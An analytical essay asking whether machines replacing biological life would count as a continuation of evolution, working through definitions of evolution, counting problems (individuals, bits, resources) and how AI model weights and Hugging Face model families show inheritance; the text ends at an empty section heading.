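# Is machine intelligence a continuation of evolution? Heritable information, genetic takeover and the replacement of biological life

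## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In biology, evolution is change in the heritable characteristics of a population over successive generations. For almost all of Earth's history, nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA, have carried nearly all of the information that passes from parent to offspring. Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked whether machines could join this process. Some go further and claim that if machines replaced all biological life, evolution would continue in another material. On that view, the end of humanity would be one more episode in a long history, which is why the claim comes up in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

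### Where the idea comes from

The comparison between machines and species is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, and by July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray had likened the gradual improvement of boats to natural selection. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes this as perhaps the first published analogy of its kind. Gray recognized that the analogy was incomplete, since boats would pass on their improvements only "if boats could engender".

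Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, was less cautious. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which a Christchurch newspaper printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius, described a "mechanical kingdom" that had sprung up after the vegetable and animal ones, and predicted that humans were building their own successors. Butler wrote that the pocket watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct, and that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He added that machines need humans to reproduce, so the two races would share the same fate until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the period, reports that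 commentators disagree even on whether he wanted to support Darwin or criticise him, and by 1865 he was describing machines as extensions of the human body.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a genetic takeover (the replacement of one hereditary material by another) was already under way, because human culture stores ever more information outside the genes. He argued that it would be complete once machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without help. The writer Tim Tyler credits Moravec with the idea in *Memetic Takeover*, and elsewhere describes it in terms of heritable information in any medium, the terms that matter most here.

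### The argument step by step

In standard form the claim is short:

1. Evolution is change over time in the frequency of heritable information in a population.
2. Machines carry heritable information.
3. If machines replaced biological life, those frequencies would change.
4. So the replacement would continue evolution.

Heritable information is information copied from parent to offspring that makes offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others in the population. A variant's frequency is its share of all the copies in that population.

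The opening premise rests on a choice of definition. Tyler, in *A New Kind of Evolution*, points out that the usual definition does not require inheritance to run through nucleic acids. In a talk on evolution textbooks, he concludes that changes in kilts and spoken languages are evolution too, since both are passed down the generations and change as they go. The textbooks he surveys disagree. Monroe Strickberger's describes culture as a second hereditary system, while Mark Ridley's excludes it, partly because ideas and institutions do not branch as cleanly as the tree of life. Tyler replies that bacteria pass genes sideways between unrelated individuals, so requiring clean branching would also exclude much of early life. That seems a good reply to Ridley's point about branching, but it does not show that the broad definition is the right one. The behavioural scientist Nettle (2017), in *Hanging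 On To The Edges*, observes that genetic and cultural change are only partly alike, and that whether culture counts as Darwinian depends on how narrowly one defines the term.

Whether machines carry heritable information is a factual question that depends on what they pass on, and to what. The Origin of Life's *Genetic Takeover*, an unsigned web essay, argues that DNA's near-monopoly has already ended, since books and discs now hold large amounts of information that people copy faithfully across generations. This is a fair point, but a blueprint on a disc is information about a machine, and its existence doesn't show that one machine inherits it from another. *Machine Evolution*, an essay on parallels between organisms and technology, counts the screens, speakers and microchips that new smartphones keep from older models as inheritance. It also concedes that technologies do not reproduce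 in a properly analogous way, because people add and remove features on purpose. Since old phones do not make new ones, the premise holds for phones only if a parent need not take any part in producing its offspring. AI systems are a stronger case because of how they store what they have learned.

Whether a replacement would change any frequencies depends on which population is counted. If people and machines are counted together, the machines' share rises to 100 per cent, as the argument requires, but if only human beings are counted, their extinction leaves no population in which to measure a share. Ridley's textbook, by Tyler's account, rules out counting different species together. If species A grows from 10 to 70 per cent of the animals in a habitat while species B falls from 90 to 30 per cent, and nothing changes within either species, Ridley says that no evolution has taken place,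 while Tyler says that it has. The argument needs Tyler's answer, so a reader can accept the frequency definition, grant that machines carry heritable information, and still reject the argument by siding with Ridley.

Even if all three premises hold, they also leave a gap in the argument, because the replacement would be a case of evolutionary change but evolution would not necessarily continue afterwards. If a single durable machine that never copies itself outlasted everything else on Earth, frequencies would have shifted as far as they could and would never change again. To say that evolution continues, a defender has to add that the machines keep making copies, that the copies differ, and that the differences are inherited. Butler's observation about reproductive organs is relevant here because these additions are only as secure as whatever does the copying.

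### What "continuation" can mean

Even with that repair, "continue" in the conclusion covers three different claims, and evidence for one often gives little or no support to the others.

One reading of "continuation" is that the same kind of process is at work. *Evolution and Memes*, an introductory text, lists the usual ingredients of evolution: replication with inheritance, variation, and natural selection. A process can have all of these and still be an untypical case. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, borrows Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes vary along several dimensions, and argues from it that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. On this reading, whether machine intelligence continues evolution may be a matter of degree. Sharing a kind of process also doesn't establish kinship. Microbes that arose independently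 on another planet would presumably evolve by natural selection, but nobody would call them a continuation of life on Earth.

People who say that machines would continue the same line of descent, as a daughter continues her mother's family, are claiming kinship. The Origin of Life's *Takeover types* defends a version of this claim for organisms displaced by a new kind of organism. It calls the displaced organisms ancestors because the newcomers could probably never have formed without them, and because the two live side by side long enough for information to pass between them. Dependence alone doesn't establish ancestry, since loaves depend on bakers but aren't descended from them. The passing of information is a better ground because it at least concerns inheritance, but its strength depends on how much information passes and by what route.

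Finally, someone may mean that what is valuable about life would carry on. Some of the earliest writers on the subject already kept this question separate from those of process and descent. In a book of 1879, the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that perform operations as intricate as human speech on a planet with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence", a passage that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes at length. Even if such machines copied themselves, varied, competed and had designs that went back to human engineers, a reader could still think that everything worth having had gone. Butler separated the questions even more plainly. He expected the machines to surpass humanity in power and self-control and to treat people kindly, but he still wanted war to the death against them.

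An unbroken line of descent can also continue with hardly any natural selection, as when a gardener grows a rose from a cutting, and then another from a cutting of that rose. Machines could turn out to be like the alien microbes, the roses, or neither.

### Terms from biology

A *gene*, in the ordinary sense, is a stretch of DNA that influences a characteristic. One human gene largely determines whether a person's blood type is A, B, AB or O. The alternative versions of a gene are its *alleles*, here A, B and O. Each person has two copies of the gene, so a village of 100 people has 200 copies. If 130 of them are O, the frequency of O is 130/200, or 65 per cent. If the frequency of O is 60 per cent among the villagers' great-grandchildren, the village has evolved, at least by the frequency definition.

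In 1966 the biologist George C. Williams treated the gene as something that could exist in any material, not only DNA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*. He counted as a gene any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours at several times the information's rate of spontaneous change. Tyler objects in *Informational Genetics* that an allele with no effect on survival would not count as an allele under this definition, and proposes the looser "a small section of heritable information". In *Against Replicator Terminology*, Tyler adds that a definition based on DNA builds an accident of Earth's chemistry into the theory and would exclude synthetic or alien life.

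Tyler has a point about aliens, but he accepts that his definition also makes culture genetic and makes it meaningless to ask whether a trait is genetic or cultural. That question is useful. It is clearer to keep "gene" for DNA and to say "heritable information" when the material does not matter. This does not weaken the argument about machines, because none of its premises refers to genes.

A *population* is the set of individuals over which someone counts frequencies, such as all the rabbits on one island. A *lineage* is a chain of ancestors and descendants, such as a racehorse's pedigree. A lineage can die out while the population it belonged to persists. The island may hold as many rabbits as ever after the last descendant of a particular doe has died.

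The *phenotype* is the body and behaviour that heritable information helps to produce. A weightlifter's muscles are part of her phenotype. Her genes and years of training both contributed to them, but her children inherit only the genes. *Fitness* is the number of offspring or copies that an individual or a type leaves, so a champion weightlifter without children has a fitness of zero and her unathletic sister with four children has a fitness of four.

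*Natural selection* is change in a population that occurs because heritable differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. When a patient takes an antibiotic, resistant bacteria survive and divide while the others die, so after a few days most of the remaining bacteria are resistant. *Genetic drift* is change in frequencies through luck. If a storm drowns half the rabbits on the island, and most of the drowned happen to be white, brown fur becomes more common even though it never helped a rabbit survive. The frequency definition covers both selection and drift, but drift does not explain why organisms suit their surroundings.

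### Terms from machine learning

A *neural network* is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a large number of simple, linked calculations. Phones usually use one to find faces in photographs. A network's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it does. In a much simplified example, one weight in a network that sorts pictures of pets might set how strongly a pointed ear counts towards the answer "cat".

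*Training* is the procedure that sets those numbers. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its answer, works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version the rule is

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight),

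and the computer applies it again and again over many examples. An email program that learns to recognise junk from the messages its users have marked as junk is a familiar product of training. *Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from the weights of an existing network and uses a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A shop might take a general-purpose language model and fine-tune it on past letters to customers, so that its replies come out in the shop's usual manner.

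Training and evolution both improve something step by step, but training changes a single network and doesn't require a population. In that respect it is closer to the weightlifter's years in the gym. Tyler and Ridley, who disagree about much else, both hold that change within one individual's lifetime is not evolution. But training also differs from change within a lifetime, because its results can be copied. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, contrasts humans with animal species in which whatever each generation has learned is lost at death, so that only changes to the genome reach the next. A network's weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, and the copy starts with everything the original gained from training.

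## Evolution defined as change in the frequency of heritable information

Under the frequency definition, evolution requires some variants to become more or less common relative to others, so copying a file of weights is not enough by itself. The idea comes from population genetics, which uses mathematics to follow genes through populations. In *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937), the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky treated evolution as a change in the genetic composition of populations. Biologists often define it more narrowly, as a change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution* describes this version as probably the most common understanding of the term.

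### The arithmetic

A hypothetical population has 1,000 organisms, half of type A and half of type B. They reproduce without mating, so each offspring has its parent's type. Each A leaves 1.1 offspring on average, each B leaves 1.0, and the parents then die. The next generation has 550 As and 500 Bs, so A's share has risen from 50 per cent to 550/1,050, or 52.4 per cent.

In general, if *p* is A's share and *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the average numbers of offspring, then

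change in *p* = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) / average offspring of the whole population.

In this example, the change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 1.05, or 2.4 percentage points. The change is zero if the two types are equally fertile. If every A and every B leaves two offspring, the population doubles to 2,000 but does not evolve, because A's share stays at 50 per cent. The change is also zero if everyone belongs to one type, because *p* or 1 − *p* is then zero.

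Over many generations the small advantage compounds:

| Generation | Type A | Type B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 550 | 500 | 52.4% |
| 10 | 1,297 | 500 | 72.2% |
| 20 | 3,364 | 500 | 87.1% |
| 50 | 58,695 | 500 | 99.2% |

Type B goes from half of the population to less than 1 per cent without losing any members. Now suppose there is only enough food for 1,000 organisms and that shortage kills both types in equal proportion. After fifty generations there are about 992 As and 8 Bs. The frequencies are the same as before, but this time B is close to extinction. Machines could likewise reach a 99 per cent share whether humanity was thriving or nearly extinct.

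### What the definition covers and what it leaves out

The definition covers drift as well as selection. Suppose A and B are equally fertile and chance alone decides which 1,000 of their offspring survive. A's share will then typically rise or fall by about 1.6 percentage points in one generation. This is not much less than the 2.4 points that A gained through its advantage, so we can't tell from one generation's figures whether selection was at work. The definition also covers migration and mutation, though a single mutation changes the frequencies very little.

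Deliberate breeding also counts as evolution because, as a biology textbook from Macmillan points out, the definition doesn't specify a mechanism. If a farmer breeds only from her white hens, her flock evolves, just as it would if a fox ate all the brown ones. Someone who accepts the definition therefore can't object to the claim about machines simply because engineers choose which systems to copy.

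Selection can also occur without evolution. An article from the National Center for Science Education quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who opened his 1930 book by saying that natural selection is not evolution. The article adds that selection also keeps a well-adapted species the same. If a few pale moths hatch each year among the dark ones, and birds eat every pale moth before it breeds, selection acts constantly while the frequencies stay the same.

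The narrow definition of evolution, as change in allele frequencies, leaves out some changes that biologists want to include. The Macmillan textbook uses the example of fruit flies, which carry two copies of each gene. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and G, and that 100 flies consist of 25 with AA, 50 with AG and 25 with GG. If the next generation has 40, 20 and 40, there are still 100 copies of each version, but the share of flies with one of each has fallen from a half to a fifth. The textbook counts this as evolution, so it defines evolution as a change in a population's genetic makeup.

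Other critics want the definition to cover more than changes in frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the allele version concerns only change within a population and doesn't mention the emergence of new species, although biologists intend it to underlie such events. Douglas Futuyma's textbook instead defines evolution as change in the properties of groups of organisms over generations, which covers everything from small shifts in gene frequencies to the changes that produced dinosaurs and oaks. John Endler's definition includes the origin of new variants as well as their spread. Leigh Van Valen moved furthest from counting genes when he described evolution in 1973 as "the control of development by ecology".

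Van Valen's interest in development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes a body, has since become common. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that the standard twentieth-century theory explains selection and inheritance well but explains little about how genetic changes produce new bodies. They cite an experiment in which a change to the genes that regulate eye development gave fruit flies fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. A table of allele frequencies would show that the altered gene was rare, but not that it could produce these structures. Erden and Faltings are computer scientists who want AI researchers to learn from biology, and they rely on other people's experiments, but the example supports their argument.

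A defender can reply that a definition doesn't have to be an explanation. Economists define inflation as a general rise in prices, and nobody rejects that definition for not explaining why prices rise. This is a good answer to the complaint about development, but the complaint about new forms is harder to dismiss when the subject is machines. Both types in the worked example exist from the start, and the arithmetic only tracks their shares. Under the frequency definition, the appearance of a slightly paler moth and that of the first machine that can build another machine are both just a rise from zero to a tiny fraction.

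### From alleles to heritable information

An allele is a stretch of DNA, so the narrow definition can't apply to machines. The argument needs a wider term, and Williams's 1966 definition of the gene was a starting point. In 1992 he added that a gene is the information a DNA molecule carries, not the molecule itself.

Tyler is right that the 1966 definition excludes neutral alleles, but its requirement that selection be several times faster than spontaneous change was also meant to limit how large a gene can be. In sexual species, parents' DNA breaks and recombines in each generation. Suppose selection gives a short stretch of DNA a 1 per cent advantage, and recombination and mutation alter one copy in 10,000 per generation. The advantage is 100 times the rate of change, so the stretch counts as a gene. A person's whole genome does not, because reproduction breaks it up in a single generation.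 A file of weights would usually count as a gene at its full length, given even slight selection, because computers copy it whole and almost without error.

Tyler sees no need for such a limit. In On Memetics (2015), his blog on cultural evolution, he says there is no compelling reason to stop complicated things from being genes. In *Informational Genetics* he admits that his looser definition avoids the question of how big a gene is.

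That omission matters more for a frequency than for most other uses of the word, because calculating a frequency requires units to count. Say a publisher has sold 1,000 copies of a cookbook with 200 recipes, then prints 1,000 copies of a new edition that replaces 20 of the recipes. The new edition makes up 50 per cent of all copies, but the new recipes make up 5 per cent of all the recipes in those copies. Both figures are correct, and Tyler's definition gives no reason to prefer either.

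Not everyone accepts the step from molecule to information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* notes that biologists' talk of codes and programs has long caused foundational problems. Tyler, by contrast, accepts the step and concludes that companies, religions, books and films are literally living things.

In *Pan-Evo* (2024), the evolutionary biologist William Sherwin goes further, proposing that living and non-living information take part in a single process, "Panevolution", with four basic operations: innovation, transmission or replication, adaptation, and movement. For him, any ordered arrangement potentially contains information, even if no one has identified a recipient who could use it. His examples include autocatalytic chemicals, which speed up the reaction that makes them. Radiation can alter such a chemical, and the altered form can displace the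 original if it makes more of itself faster, which Sherwin regards as adaptation even though the chemicals are not alive.

Replacing alleles with heritable information widens the definition of evolution, but the word "heritable" still excludes a great deal. Grass fires don't qualify, even though their sparks start new fires, because the heat and colour of a new fire depend on the grass beneath it and not on the fire that the spark came from. Rusting cars and ageing stars don't qualify either, because they change without leaving offspring. Languages, recipes and computer viruses do qualify, and so does an autocatalytic chemical if its altered form produces more of the altered form.

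The definition loses these exclusions if "heritable" is dropped or if persistence counts as copying, since a mountain closely resembles what it was the day before. *Pan-Evo* comes close to this. Sherwin's examples of movement include winds and the plates of the Earth's crust. He writes that several of the four operations will often be at work together, but it is unclear whether one would be enough. If one is enough, a drifting continent takes part in Panevolution, and it is hard to think of anything that would be excluded. If all four are needed, the theory is much more informative but applies to far fewer things. Sherwin warns that two equations of similar form need not represent the same thing, and the warning applies equally to similar lists of operations.

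Widening the definition makes the claim about machines easier to defend but less interesting. Even under the narrowest definition, evolution would continue if a disaster killed every plant and animal and left only bacteria. Evolution would therefore continue after humanity in many possible futures, including some without machines.

### The denominator problem

A frequency is a fraction, and the wider definition makes it hard to say what belongs in the denominator. In genetics, the denominator is the number of copies of the relevant chromosome in the population. The gene for ABO blood type, for example, has a fixed position, or *locus*, and each copy of its chromosome carries exactly one version of the gene there. O's share can therefore rise only if the combined share of A and B falls.

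A human genome and the weights of a language model have no locus in common, so they are not alternative versions of the same thing. One can still calculate each as a percentage of their combined total, but the result may not mean much. If a village has 100 people and 300 books, books make up 75 per cent of the total. A delivery of 100 more books raises the figure to 80 per cent. Few people would say that the village had evolved, even though books carry heritable information in Tyler's sense.

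Comparisons are easier between things of the same kind. If a company runs either the old or the new version of a chatbot on each of its servers, the two versions compete much as two alleles do, and their frequencies are clear. Frequencies are harder to define when people and machines are counted in the same population, as they must be if the replacement of people by machines is to count as evolution.

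Sherwin offers one way to draw the boundary by extending the idea of a species to a "panspecies", whose members affect one another's information more by exchanging it than by competing. Members of different panspecies affect one another mainly through competition, cooperation or predation. He suggests that if machines come to design and produce themselves, their information may separate from the information that humans transmit, and that this separation may already have begun. If frequencies should be counted within a panspecies, the separation poses a difficulty for the argument. People and machines would belong to the same population while they exchanged information heavily, but would split into separate populations as machines became independent enough to replace people. Sherwin could still call the replacement Panevolution, because he applies the term to whole ecosystems, but it would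 not be a change of frequencies within one panspecies.

A defender who wants to keep people and machines in one population needs something countable that both have. Individuals, bits and resources are the obvious candidates.

### Counting individuals

Population geneticists normally count individuals or the gene copies inside them. AI systems are harder to count than people because a company may run one file of weights on 10,000 machines at once, and an observer could call this one individual or 10,000. If a technician then switches off half of the machines, the population has either stayed the same or halved, depending on which count the observer uses.

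Even if we agree on how to count machines, the result depends on which living things we include in the total. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the number of living cells on Earth at about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, most of them bacteria and other cells without a nucleus. If each single-celled organism and each person counts as one individual, humans are a few parts in 10<sup>21</sup> of the total, and replacing every person with a machine would not visibly change the frequencies. If we count only people and machines, the change is enormous, but the only reason to choose that population is to get the desired answer.

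### Counting bits

Since the definition concerns information, one could instead measure information directly. The best-known comparison is in *Information in the Biosphere*, where Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) argue that digital technology is bringing about an evolutionary transition comparable to the arrival of DNA or of language. They base this partly on an estimate of how much information the biosphere and digital technology each hold.

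They put digital storage in 2014 at about 5 zettabytes (5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes). For DNA they use Landenmark and colleagues' total of 5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> base pairs. Each base pair has four possible forms and so holds two bits. An eight-bit byte can therefore store four base pairs, which makes the DNA total 1.325 × 10<sup>37</sup> bytes. They calculate that digital storage, growing at 30 to 38 per cent a year, will rival all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years.

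The conversion to bytes is correct, but the abstract says that digital information has already reached "a similar magnitude" to information in the biosphere, while the paper's own figures put the information in DNA about 2.7 million billion times higher. The digital total is about 500 times larger than one genome for each living person, which comes to about 10<sup>19</sup> bytes. The forecast of 110 years also assumes the top growth rate, 38 per cent. It would be about 135 years at 30 per cent, and about 128 at the doubling time of two and a half years that the paper gives elsewhere. The authors' popular article in The Conversation describes the internet's storage capacity as approaching 10<sup>24</sup> bytes, 200 times the figure in their paper. The paper uses 10<sup>24</sup> for planned facilities and for what the digital world might hold.

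Landenmark and colleagues give a margin of about two-thirds in either direction for their DNA estimate, but with growth of 30 per cent a year, an error of that size would move the date by less than five years.

The growth rate matters far more, and judging by later figures, it was too high. If storage had grown from 5 zettabytes in 2014 at 30 to 38 per cent a year, it would have reached 31 to 48 zettabytes by 2021. *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*, from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC), cites an installed base of 7.9 zettabytes for that year. Some of the gap may come from different methods. Gillings and colleagues extrapolated from a study published in 2011, while IDC subtracts failed devices, according to I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019).

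IDC's growth forecasts were lower as well. StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) gives a forecast of 17.8 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, and Statista gives 19.2 per cent for 2020 to 2025. Starting from 7.9 zettabytes, these rates put the crossing point 200 to 215 years after 2021. More recently, IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) describes "uncertainty and restraint" in the expansion of capacity. IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* covers one part of the market, the external storage systems that businesses buy, and forecasts that shipped capacity will fall in 2026 while rising prices increase spending. Growth rates projected over two centuries are not very reliable, but the 110-year figure is out of date.

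Better data would not fix the comparison, because the result also depends on what counts as separate information. Landenmark and colleagues treat every base pair as unique, so two identical bacteria count twice. They argue that even identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings. An alternative is to count one genome per species. Sherwin gives a rough figure of five million species of organisms whose cells have nuclei, a group that includes all plants and animals. If each species had a genome of average plant size, 5,958 million base pairs, one copy per species would take up about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. Digital storage in 2014 was already almost 700,000 times larger. Changing the rule for duplicates therefore turns an overwhelming lead for DNA into a large lead for computers, although this calculation ignores bacteria and all variation within species, and a fair version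 would also have to remove duplicate files.

Counting duplicates is right in principle when measuring frequency, since a common variant is one with many copies. But most of the copies in the DNA total have no prospect of being passed to offspring. Plants hold about 69 per cent of that DNA, much of it in cells that will never contribute to a seed. As an oak grows, it adds billions of copies of its genome, so by this count oak DNA becomes more frequent even if the tree never produces an acorn. Tyler and Ridley both exclude such growth within one lifetime from evolution. Counting all digital storage has the same problem, because it includes holiday videos and old emails that no machine will inherit.

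Bits also measure capacity better than content. Sherwin illustrates this with the letters of "hello how are you", which have a Shannon entropy (a standard measure of how much a set of symbols could encode) of 2.11 when run together as a string. The same letters scrambled also score 2.11, although the result is meaningless in English. By this measure, a disk full of random digits would count as much as a disk full of model weights.

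The total for digital information can also grow without the total for DNA shrinking. Gillings and colleagues write that digital replicators "simply compete for reproduction" and do not compete for resources in quite the way organisms do. If so, digital information could overtake DNA while every organism on Earth carried on as before, like type B in the table. Other measures can give other answers. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) compares living and technological systems by the bits they transmit per second and mentions earlier work that compared them by mass. None of these measures makes a genome and a model's weights rival versions of the same thing.

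### Counting shares of resources

Machines and living things can compete for resources. A field can't hold both wheat and a data centre, so a gain for one is a loss for the other, as with alleles at a locus. In Sherwin's account of selection, heritable variants become more numerous when they are better at converting resources into copies of themselves, and he allows that non-living systems could compete with living ones in this way. On this view, if machines and their power supplies took over land from a valley's farms and woods, machines would have gained on living things in a sense that doesn't depend on how anyone counts files.

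The choice of resource still affects the answer. Gillings and colleagues reported in 2016 that data centres' share of global electricity use had risen from 1 to almost 3 per cent in a decade. Wild animals don't use electricity, so this is little evidence about whether machines compete with them. Sherwin expects people and machines to want different places. Water and oxygen damage machines, but machines can tolerate far more heat, cold and radiation than people can, so he suggests that intelligent machines might prefer the Moon or Mars. If he is right, machines could take a large share of the solar system's resources with little loss to life on Earth.

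A larger problem is that shares of resources can change without any heritable change. A family that turns up its heating uses more energy with the same genes. A desert can spread over a forest, although deserts don't reproduce. A defender of this measure could count only the resources that go into making copies, but the count would then describe which kinds of thing occupy a place. Measuring the takeover in hectares still doesn't answer Ridley's objection to counting different species together.

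Of the three, resources give the most meaningful denominator for a replacement of people by machines, because the losses on one side are real. But they measure an ecological event, and calling that event evolution requires a further argument. The defender could also abandon frequencies and use Endler's broader definition, which he summed up as "descent with modification". Descent needs no common denominator, but it needs ancestors and descendants, so the argument would then depend on what machines inherit and from whom.

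## What AI systems inherit from earlier AI systems

A new AI system can resemble an older one without inheriting anything from it. A tomato plant and its seedlings grow under the same sun, which helps make them alike, but the plant doesn't pass the sun on. Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, uses "heredity" for the relation between parents and offspring, measured by correlation, and "inheritance" for one kind of process that produces it. Things that persist in the surroundings, like the sun, can also produce this correlation.

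We can tell inheritance from persistence by asking whether a change in the parent would have changed the offspring. A mutation in the tomato's genes could change its seedlings, but nothing that happens to the tomato changes the sun. Copying is not always inheritance either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a requirement, from the philosopher Kim Sterelny and two co-authors, that copies themselves give rise to copies. If a shop prints every poster from the same master file, a scratch on one poster never appears on the next, so the posters do not form a line of descent.

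### Material overlap

Griesemer argues that a chain of copies is not enough for reproduction. Some parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent, a requirement he calls material overlap. A photocopy of a painting shares no material with the original, but half of the torn canvas does. When a cell divides, each daughter receives working parts of the old cell, including one of the two strands of each DNA molecule. Griesemer thinks this matters because these parts already work, whereas a blueprint is useless unless the receiver has the machinery to act on it. That machinery can be complex, just as a photocopier has to be far more complicated than the pages it copies.

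A file of weights does not meet this requirement. Copying it creates new electric charges or magnetic patterns on another disk, and the copy does nothing without a computer, software and a power supply. But Griesemer uses material overlap to distinguish biological evolution from other kinds of evolution, which he accepts also exist. Under his test, AI systems belong to cultural evolution, along with books and songs.

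Material overlap also fades quickly in living things. After ten rounds of division, a bacterium has 1,024 descendants, and at most two of them contain a complete strand of its original chromosome. The others share only the sequence. Over many generations, then, only a pattern lasts, and computers preserve patterns very well. Griesemer's point about machinery is harder to answer, because bacteria, unlike weight files, carry their own copying machinery.

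### Limited and unlimited heredity

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry classified replicators by how many different forms they can take and pass on. *A New Replicator*, a theoretical paper, quotes their definition of limited replicators as those that "can exist and be replicated in only a few stable states". Unlimited replicators can encode a practically infinite number of varieties. Szathmáry later added that heredity is limited if there are fewer possible types than individuals. A self-copying chemical with three forms therefore has limited heredity in a beaker of billions of molecules, and its population soon has no new types left to produce. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, so no population could contain them all.

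A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible weight files. Nearly all would be useless, as nearly all random DNA would be, but the useful ones almost certainly outnumber those anybody could ever build.

### Weights

Weights are the closest thing to genes that one AI system can take from another. Computers copy the weights exactly, and developers then alter the copy, usually by fine-tuning it. These alterations are the mutations. Developers also make *quantised* copies, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and the resulting rounding errors are mutations too.

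In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) measured how large such changes are. They trained ten image-recognition networks from scratch, with the same design and the same pictures, and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. Treating each set of weights as a point in space, they found that fine-tuned models were on average 325 away from their ancestor, with wide variation, while the ancestors were 2,753 away from one another. The size of the change depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of weight. The average distance was 448 with one common optimiser and about 3 with another.

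Ancestry also affected performance. Seven of the ancestors had learned from labelled pictures and three from unlabelled ones. After fine-tuning on a new set of pictures, the descendants of the seven averaged 79 per cent accuracy and the descendants of the three averaged 75 per cent. The difference in how the ancestors were trained thus affected their descendants, as inheritance requires.

Ancestry is hard to work out from weights alone. Falk and colleagues tested an existing method for reconstructing family trees and scored it from 0 to 1, with penalties for both false and missing links. It scored 0.82 when the related models were snapshots from a single training run. The score fell to 0.09 when the child models differed in the random numbers used in fine-tuning, and to zero when they differed in optimiser. Large-scale maps of descent therefore have to rely mainly on what developers report.

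### The family trees on Hugging Face

Many of those reports are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then public on the site. Some records include a tag naming the model that the developer started from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep. One of the smaller trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, thirteen of them quantised copies and five of them fine-tuned models. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children.

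To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated the text of each model's record as its DNA. A record includes details such as the model's task, languages, licence and software library. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight than common ones, and scored the overlap between two records from 0 to 1. They got similar results with other measures and with *model cards*, the documents in which developers describe their models. They used only fine-tuned models for these comparisons, because merged models have several parents and quantised copies rarely have offspring.

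Members of a family resembled one another much more than random pairs did. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If each child changes 10 per cent of its traits at random, it differs from its parent in 10 per cent of traits but from its sibling in about 19 per cent. The siblings must therefore tend to change in the same ways.

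Laufer and colleagues found such tendencies in every trait they examined and call them "drifts", although genetic drift in biology has no direction.

- **Licences:** About 15 per cent of children had a different licence from their parent. Most changes ran from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" ones, which require later versions to stay open. Some of these changes may break the original terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, obliges developers to pass the same agreement on to anyone who receives a modified version.
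- **Tasks:** The listed task changed in 23 per cent of cases, generally from basic jobs such as extracting features, through translating and generating text, to classification.
- **Languages:** Models that listed many languages had descendants that listed only a few, most often English.
- **Documentation:** A child's card was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30 per cent of derived models had cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them.

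This is good evidence of family resemblance among the records, but much weaker evidence about the models themselves, since Laufer and colleagues examined neither weights nor code. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, and can delete "Chinese" from its list of languages without making it any worse at Chinese. Siblings may also resemble each other partly because developers who use the same fine-tuning software get the same automatic text, which is closer to the effect of a shared environment than to inheritance. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks, so counting that tag would make them look more alike.

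The trees also include only the links that developers logged, and they leave out closed commercial models. When a company releases a model in several sizes, each size usually starts a separate family. Hugging Face has also changed its forms over the years, and a change to a form can look like a new trait in the models.

Licences suit the frequency definition in one respect, because each model has only one. They are therefore alternatives, like alleles, and anyone can calculate their frequencies. But the 1.86 million models have only 162 types of licence among them, so this is limited heredity.

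### Merging as recombination

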